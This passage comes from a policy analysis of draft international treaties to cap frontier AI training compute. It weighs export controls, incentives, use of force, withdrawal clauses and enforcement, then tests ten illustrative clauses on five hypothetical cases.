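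The pollution case supports the argument about provinces, but it also shows that Beijing can enforce a rule when it wants to. China's civil nuclear industry is a closer precedent, since its regulators sit within party-led ministries and work alongside international inspectors. The critic's main recommendation is therefore that a treaty should require competence and outside verification instead of independence, which would be sensible for every country. American states also compete for data centres, and the critic thinks the United States and its leading companies may currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement.

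China's official position is more favourable to international rules than this analysis might suggest. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 called for AI to remain under human control, and in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Prominent Chinese computer scientists, including Andrew Yao, joined Western colleagues in 2024 in calling for limits on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. But the 2023 initiative also opposed exclusive groups and using technological monopolies to hold back other countries. Beijing could support a cap that applied to everyone equally and still reject a treaty whose main sanction was to withhold chips. None of these statements commits China to admitting foreign inspectors.

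### Countries that never join

Miotti and Wasil's treaty would take effect 60 days after two countries had ratified it, so almost every country might be outside it at first. Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country by offering security and access to computing and, where necessary, by imposing sanctions.

The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the most detailed export controls. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, and the agency would track each sale. The agency would approve sales of chipmaking machines only after judging whether the buyer might divert them or leave the treaty. It would normally refuse sales of either chips or machines to non-members.

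Beyond AI hardware, the draft would also require authorisation for non-members to receive other chips made with 28-nanometre technology or better. Manufacturers have used that technology since about 2011, and cars, phones and household electronics contain such chips. The rule would change little if the agency were lenient, but a strict agency could cripple a non-member's economy. This power would put heavy pressure on small countries to join, but it would also harm people who had nothing to do with AI.

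Trade is a promising enforcement tool. Scholefield and colleagues cite research which found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. They also describe a proposal by Trager and co-authors under which an international organisation would certify countries that met its safety standards. To keep their certificates, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

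Export controls also have more time to work against a non-member than against a member. A country without a large data centre has to build one first. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how such agreements might end, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale site allows twelve. Other governments could use that time to block deliveries. They would get no such warning from a non-member that already has a large data centre or makes its own chips.

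### Rewards for staying out of the race

Forethought's proposal would offer non-members in good standing a share of the profits, access to some models and promises about sovereignty, but only members could buy frontier chips. The offer suits countries with no prospect of building superintelligence, so the important test is whether China would accept it. With about 17 per cent of the world's population, China would receive about 0.9 per cent of the project's equity. If China would make as much profit by winning the race on its own as the project would, a 1 per cent chance of winning would be worth more than that share. If it would make only half as much, a 2 per cent chance would be enough.

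The profits alone therefore can't outweigh the gain from defecting. Access to models and trade is worth more than the profits, but it matters less to a country that makes good models and already faces export controls. The promise that members won't use AI to violate China's sovereignty would be the most valuable reward if China could rely on it. But China would be giving up its own programme now, and the coalition might later be too powerful for anyone to make it keep the promise, so China would have reason to prefer its own deterrent.

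Members could strengthen the offer by delivering more of the benefits early, before the project had built AGI, and by letting countries in good standing buy chips for monitored data centres. A country would then have something to lose each month. Even so, these rewards would probably leave the main rival undecided, while winning over countries that were never going to race.

### The use of force

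Scher and colleagues would allow a party to act against any country, member or not, given credible evidence that the country is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to start. The party could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Except in an emergency, it should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its target and its conditions for stopping, limit harm to civilians and essential services, and seek neither territory nor a change of government. Other parties would promise not to retaliate.

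Bombing a data centre to enforce the limits could start a war. If the United States bombed one in China, China's leaders would have to decide within hours whether the attack was limited or whether missile bases were next. A treaty clause forbidding reprisals would have little influence on that decision. They might also think the danger from AI was a pretext for destroying China's industry, particularly if they had never believed in that danger.

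Two other provisions make this worse. The draft presumes that anyone who breaks its limits is trying to build superintelligence, so an unauthorised medical model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP could give another country grounds for an attack. The only other condition is that the force be necessary and proportionate. The executive council would review each attack afterwards, but by consensus, so the United States or China could veto a finding against its own attack. The treaty should at least require separate evidence of danger before anyone uses force, and exclude the attacker from the review.

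The legal basis is weak as well. The draft appeals to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments interpret this to include attacks that are about to happen, but training a model is not an armed attack. Members could perhaps consent in advance to action on their own territory, but they can't do so for a country that never joined.

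Scher and colleagues reply that states will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty says, and that stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and makes abuse harder. They point to past attempts to stop nuclear programmes: the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors, the Stuxnet computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. They also consider one superintelligence about as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so they accept the risk of a smaller conflict.

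The precedents show that states do use force for this purpose, but neither target had nuclear weapons. The attacks also disrupted verification. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq as the bombing began in 1998 and didn't return for almost four years, and Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors shortly after the 2025 strikes. Bombing can't destroy a finished model if someone has copied its weights elsewhere.

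Force is most useful against a large, slow project in a country that can't retaliate, and least useful against a seven-hour run by a nuclear power. A government convinced that extinction was close might still use it. For other governments, the clause would help deter small states but create dangerous uncertainty about whether large states would use force against each other.

### Withdrawal

Arms control treaties usually let a country leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The notice periods vary.

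| Agreement or proposal | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | Statement of reasons |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Statement of reasons |
| Outer Space Treaty | 1 year | None |
| *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* | 4 months | – |
| Miotti and Wasil | 6 months | Statement of reasons |
| Scher and colleagues | 12 months | Surrender or disabling of larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

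North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little withdrawal clauses can restrain a determined government. It gave notice in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it revived the old notice and declared that it had to wait only one more day. It tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council responded with sanctions, which did not end the programme.

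Under Miotti and Wasil's clause, the same country could leave after six months with all its data centres. The clause also wouldn't stop it from reviving a suspended notice, so a treaty should state that suspended notices lapse. The clause proposed by Scher and colleagues is much stronger on paper because the country would have to give up its means of cheating before it left and would remain subject to sanctions and force afterwards. But a government that leaves in order to build superintelligence won't hand over its chips first, and Scher and colleagues cite North Korea to show how hard this is. If the United States or China withdrew, it could also block the transfer of its hardware, because the executive council must approve the destination and both countries would have a veto on the council.

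North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 45 months after withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and diplomacy failed even with that much time. A country that had 100,000 H100s when it left an AI treaty could pass 10^24 FLOP the same day. The only warning would be the notice period, if the country respected it.

A long notice period for withdrawal can put members who obey the rules at a disadvantage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a non-member that suddenly acquires enough chips to match the leading signatories. Those signatories would need to leave in time to stay ahead, and the study compares a four-month notice period with the fastest known construction time. Four months would be fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements. Scher and colleagues require twelve months, which could leave members bound while an outsider overtook them.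 They propose stopping the outsider, by force if necessary, because they don't want anyone to win the race. The case for a quick exit is stronger if a treaty rules out force.

The problem remains even if the agreement has a fixed end date. Developers confident that governments wouldn't renew it could spend its last months preparing to train as soon as it expired.

### If the central body or its host breaks the limit

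A central laboratory's limit is harder to enforce than a company's, because courts normally can't give orders to an international organisation. If TAISC's laboratory exceeded its limit, for example, other countries would have nothing comparable, because they would have obeyed a much lower cap.

Scher and colleagues' complaints procedure covers disputes between states but not complaints against the technical body. The executive council can dismiss the body's director-general, but only if both the United States and China agree. These checks are tolerable for an inspectorate, which would have little to gain from breaking the cap, but they would be inadequate for a laboratory.

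A more serious gap in Forethought's project is that the United States could use its 52 per cent of the votes to block any action against itself, because enforcing the project's agreements counts as a major decision. The other founders would have to rely on the proposed shutdown switches or refuse to supply chipmaking equipment. Forethought lists stronger threats that countries might make against a purely American project, including cyber attacks, strikes on data centres and war, but Canada or the Netherlands could hardly make such threats credibly.

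The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the simplest rule. Scholefield and colleagues do not exempt an international research institute, so its host government would have to halt its work, like anyone else's, if the safety institutes found the risk unacceptable. The rule works if the laboratory disobeys its host government, but not if that government supports it.

If the laboratory's host breaks the limit, international law allows other members to suspend their own obligations if the breach is serious, but they would then be free to restart a race in which the host was already far ahead. A better protection is to keep the laboratory dependent on permission that the host doesn't control. Its chips could require licences from other members, each covering only the next approved amount of training. To exceed the limit, the host would have to bypass the hardware controls. If it failed, training would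 stop even if the members couldn't agree on a punishment.

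## An illustrative set of clauses, tested on five cases

The ten clauses below combine provisions from several drafts into one short illustrative text. No government or research group has proposed them, and they are not a recommendation. Putting them side by side shows how choices about limits, votes and inspections affect one another. Square brackets mark disputed numbers and give the range in the drafts.

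The clauses assume three bodies: a Laboratory that trains large models, an Inspectorate that checks the Laboratory and everyone else, and a Council of 15 states that governs both. The Council is modelled on the one in the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, which reserves five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and fills the other ten by election. The Council decides by simple majority unless a clause states otherwise.

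### The text

> **Clause 1. Unit of account.** Training compute means all operations, integer or floating-point, used to train a model. An operation on numbers longer than 16 bits counts in proportion to their length, and any other operation counts once. A model's total includes the training of every earlier model whose weights it uses. For models older than this treaty, only new training counts, up to [zero to 10^23 FLOP] in all.

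The rule on number formats follows Scher and colleagues. Counting a model's ancestors is closer to the European Commission's approach, and it stops developers from splitting one large run into many small ones. The clause leaves out teacher models, so that small distilled models stay legal.

> Clause 2: external cap. No Party shall train a model whose total exceeds [10^23 to 10^27 FLOP]. Each Party shall prevent everyone in its territory, and its own companies abroad, from doing so or helping others to do so.

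This clause bans training but lets people keep older models, as Scher and colleagues propose. Miotti and Wasil would also ban possession and use. The duty to control companies abroad adapts a research rule by Scher and colleagues. They had in mind a company in one country with an employee in a second country who operates chips in a third.

> Clause 3: monitoring threshold. A developer shall declare any training run above [10^21 to 10^22 FLOP] before starting it. The Inspectorate may refuse the run within 30 days, giving reasons. If it does not respond in that time, the run is approved. The Inspectorate shall keep the developer's code and data secret unless it finds a breach.

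The deadline and the secrecy rule come from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, although that draft lets the agency extend its review repeatedly. The clause leaves out the separate American and Chinese vetoes that Scher and colleagues want, but both countries might insist on them.

> Clause 4: the Laboratory's cap. The Laboratory may train models with up to [10^24 FLOP to no limit]. A panel of outside experts may raise this cap, to at most three times its current level, only after accepting a safety case.

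The fixed cap follows TAISC, which sets it at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The outside panel and the maximum step are additions that cause a delay whenever the evidence is inconclusive.

> Clause 5: exceptions. The Council may, by a two-thirds vote, let an applicant exceed the external cap for one stated purpose. The run may use at most ten times the cap, its training data must come from the stated field, and inspectors must be present.

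The two-thirds vote comes from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, and the other conditions are additions. A run needs only ten votes, so the ten elected members could approve one even if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all opposed it. Scher and colleagues rule this out by giving the United States and China a veto.

> Clause 6: revision. The Council may lower any limit by a simple majority and raise any limit by two-thirds. In an emergency, the Director-General may lower limits at once for 30 days. A run may continue under the limit in force when it started.

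Both MIRI drafts contain the 30-day power, but they also let the Director-General raise limits. In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the council then has 24 hours to seek consensus before a majority of those voting decides. That draft sets the quorum at ten members, so six could keep a cut in force.

> **Clause 7. Declaration of clusters.** Within 120 days, each Party shall declare the location, number and type of chips in every cluster larger than [8 to 16 H100-equivalents]. It shall update the list every 90 days.

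The 16-H100 threshold follows Scher and colleagues, while Miotti and Wasil mention only "large concentrations" of hardware. Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* explains that 16 is twice the number the accompanying book treats as clearly safe. Scher and colleagues also cover any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, to hinder secret training across several sites. The clause omits this memory test for simplicity.

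> **Clause 8: Inspection.** Inspectors may enter any declared cluster and any part of the Laboratory at any time, and any other site within 24 hours of a Council vote. A Party under suspicion has no vote. The Inspectorate has its own budget and reports on the Laboratory directly to all Parties.

The 24-hour rule and the majority vote come from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, and the rest is new. That draft also divides the costs among all parties on a scale based on the UN's. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, only the council's members would pay, so the inspectors would at first depend on Washington and Beijing for their salaries.

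> Clause 9: breach and non-parties. If the Inspectorate reports that a Party has exceeded a limit or shut inspectors out, the other Parties shall stop supplying it with AI chips and chipmaking equipment until the Council votes to resume. Parties shall not supply AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty.

Scher and colleagues would wait for the accused government's explanation and a council decision before imposing the sanction. They allow five days for the explanation, half the time in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The clause instead makes the sanction automatic, so nobody can veto it, but this gives the Inspectorate great power. The clause also omits the military action that both MIRI drafts permit.

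> Clause 10: withdrawal. A Party may leave after [6 to 12 months'] notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. Before leaving, it shall hand over or disable its declared clusters. If it suspends its notice, the notice lapses.

The duty to give up hardware comes from Scher and colleagues, and the clause's last sentence closes the loophole that North Korea used. The clause makes leaving harder but doesn't forbid it. A treaty without an end date can still collapse, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did after the United States left in 2019, citing Russian violations.

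### Treaty and annex

A treaty's main text usually needs the consent of every government that joins, and often of its parliament, so it should contain the duties and voting rules. An annex can hold whatever has to change quickly. Both MIRI drafts put their numbers in the main articles for clarity, but note that a real agreement would probably put such details elsewhere.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of inspections to separate agreements between each country and the IAEA. The START I treaty of 1991 dealt with the locations of nuclear weapons in a classified side agreement, a model that would suit a register of military data centres.

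The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. That limit could stay the same because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, but a FLOP limit has to change as better algorithms get more out of each operation.

| Clause | Treaty | Annex |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unit | Which training counts | Conversion between number formats, accepted ways of estimating |
| 2. External cap | The ban and whom it binds | The level |
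| 3. Monitoring | The duty to declare, the 30-day deadline | The level, the forms |
| 4. Laboratory | The panel, the largest permitted step | The current cap, the contents of a safety case |
| 5. Exceptions | The vote, the ceiling of ten times the cap | The data allowed in each field |
| 6. Revision | All of it | – |
| 7. Declaration | The duty and its deadlines | The cluster size, a confidential list of sites |
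| 8. Inspection | Rights of access, the separate budget | Sensors, cameras, travel arrangements |
| 9. Breach | The automatic sanction | The list of controlled equipment |
| 10. Withdrawal | All of it | Ways of disabling chips |

In the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, a conference of all parties revises the annexes, and it normally meets once a year. A smaller council can change the FLOP limits in the main text by itself. Moving those limits into an annex without changing the rules would therefore slow revision. Clause 6 avoids this delay by giving the Council control of the annex.

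Amending the articles of that draft is harder still. A third of the parties must support considering a proposal, and every party must then accept it. If the council recommends the change, it passes unless a party objects within 90 days, so one government can block an amendment either way. Scholefield and colleagues, by contrast, let the AI safety institutes set the level of their threshold.

The Council could use the annex to loosen the treaty as easily as to update it, which is a danger. Under clause 6, ten governments could raise the external cap from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP in an afternoon. The treaty could set a maximum that the annex may never exceed, but governments would then have to amend the treaty to adopt a higher limit, even if research later showed that it was safe.

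### Five cases

The cases assume an external cap of 10^24 FLOP, a monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a Laboratory cap of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a cluster limit of 16 H100s. They also assume an allowance of 10^23 FLOP for retraining older models, and that all chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

#### A medical consortium wants a larger run

A group of hospitals wants to train a model that designs cancer drugs. The training run needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP and would cost about $5 million. Under Clause 5, the hospitals need ten votes on the Council because the run is within the ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. *A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a forum reply to Miotti and Wasil's draft, would refuse even this request.

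Clause 5 can still fail even if the Council agrees and the hospitals keep every promise. Data about which molecules heal people also contain information about which ones poison them, so a model trained only on medical data might help someone design a toxin. The clause controls how the hospitals train the model but not what they do with it, so they could publish its weights as soon as training ends.

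A redraft could add: "The applicant may release the model only after the Inspectorate has tested it and agreed." The Inspectorate could run the tests in its own facilities, as both MIRI drafts provide for declared models, without giving other governments access. The hospitals might then spend $5 million on a model they can't release. Because capability tests are unreliable, inspectors would also sometimes hold back a harmless model or pass a dangerous one.

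#### The Laboratory fears a rival

The Laboratory has trained a model at its cap when intelligence reports suggest that another country is close to superintelligence. The Laboratory asks to use 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, three times its cap. Under clause 4 the panel has to refuse, because a rival's progress is not evidence that the Laboratory's next model would be safe.

Clause 6 then undermines clause 4. It lets the Council raise "any limit" by a two-thirds vote, so ten frightened governments could overrule the panel the same evening. With 100,000 H100s, the Laboratory would finish the larger run in about 22 days, and the model would exist even if the reports later turned out to be wrong.

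A better version of clause 6 would exclude the Laboratory's cap, so that only the panel could raise it. The Council would have to answer the reports by ordering an inspection of the suspected sites. This version has a serious drawback if the rival is real. Inspectors might not find a hidden project, and they have no right to enter a country outside the treaty. The Laboratory would have to wait, and members who believed the reports might leave the treaty and build larger systems at home.

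Forethought's project would avoid this conflict because its treaty text sets no numerical limit on the project's own runs. Without such a limit, nothing in the text would force the project's managers to check the reports before acting on them.

#### The host seizes the data centre

Soldiers from the host country occupy the Laboratory's only data centre, which contains 100,000 H100s, and send the inspectors away. Clause 8 gives the inspectors a right to return. Clause 9 stops all sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to the host as soon as the Inspectorate reports the seizure.

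Both clauses work as written, but neither stops the host. The host has the chips it needs and could train a model up to the Laboratory's cap in about a week. It may not need to train one, because none of the ten clauses restricts the use of a finished model. Clause 10 would not stop it either, because a government that seizes a building is unlikely to give a year's notice and disable the chips inside.

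The treaty could require the Laboratory's chips to stop unless they receive a new licence every day, with at least ten Council members contributing to each one. The host could disconnect the shutdown switches described in Forethought's summary, but the chips would stop if it cut off the licences.

The licence period has to be short. A weekly licence would let the host perform 2.4 × 10^25 operations, almost the Laboratory's full cap, before the chips stopped. A daily licence would limit the host to about 3.5 × 10^24.

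Any six Council members could then halt the Laboratory's research for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a trade dispute. The Laboratory might also have to wait years for chips secure enough to resist the host, and the licences wouldn't protect any unencrypted weights.

#### A published method cuts training costs tenfold

A university group publishes a method that trains equally capable models with a tenth of the operations. The ten clauses don't restrict research, so publishing the method doesn't violate them. Developers can now build models that used to take 10^25 FLOP while staying under the cap.

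This case falls under Clause 6, which lets the Director-General lower every limit tenfold on the day of publication and lets a simple majority of the Council keep the new limits after 30 days. The external cap falls to 10^23 FLOP and the Laboratory's cap to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Cutting both matters because, if only the external cap fell, the Laboratory could use 250 times as much compute as outsiders instead of 25 times.

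Clause 7 fails because clusters of up to 16 H100s don't appear on the register. Such a cluster can now reach the cap in six months instead of five years, and the new limit on retraining older models, 10^22 FLOP, in 18 days. The Council could cut the maximum size of an unregistered cluster to one or two chips, but inspectors wouldn't know who owned the chips.

A redraft of clause 7 would make sellers register every data-centre chip from the start, though inspectors would monitor only the larger clusters. The Council could then lower the size at which monitoring starts without a new search for chips. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip but left it out, partly because they expected few chips to remain unaccounted for once governments had listed the clusters. Registration would give every small laboratory more paperwork and less privacy, to prepare for an emergency that may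 never happen. It would also miss chips bought before the treaty.

Clause 6 also has a smaller gap. A developer whose run had already begun could switch to the new method partway through and finish under the old limit. The clause should protect a run only if the developer keeps to the method it declared, but that condition would delay harmless improvements until inspectors approved them.

The MIRI drafts restrict such research and require each country to set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries. That system might work if the researchers recognised the importance of their result and reported it before publishing.

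#### A non-party trains on imported chips

A country outside the treaty imported 5,000 H100s before the treaty took effect. It uses them for about 17 days to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Clause 2 doesn't bind this country. A company from a member state would break the rules by helping, but the country's own engineers wouldn't.

Clause 9 is the only one that applies, and it cuts off future supplies. According to Scher and colleagues, AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so the ban would gradually weaken the country's programme. This effect would come far too late to affect a 17-day run. The country could still rent monitored chips in a member state. Scher and colleagues also leave this route open, though they note that members could close it.

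The ban could also hurt Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips. Its disputed status might keep it from joining the treaty, and clause 9, read literally, would then forbid members to sell it the machines it needs to make those chips. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

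Clause 9 could allow supplies to any state or territory outside the treaty that accepts inspection of all its clusters. This would solve the Taiwanese problem and give the country with 5,000 chips a reason to admit inspectors when it needed replacements. But governments would have less reason to join if they could get chips without accepting the other duties. A country could also build up a large stock under inspection and then expel the inspectors.

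As a safeguard against that, Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss configuring hardware so that only authorised operators can run very large clusters. This would work for new chips, if engineers could make it secure, but not for the 5,000 already in the country. To stop that first run, the MIRI drafts would allow sabotage or an air strike, while the strongest measure in the ten clauses is a trade ban.
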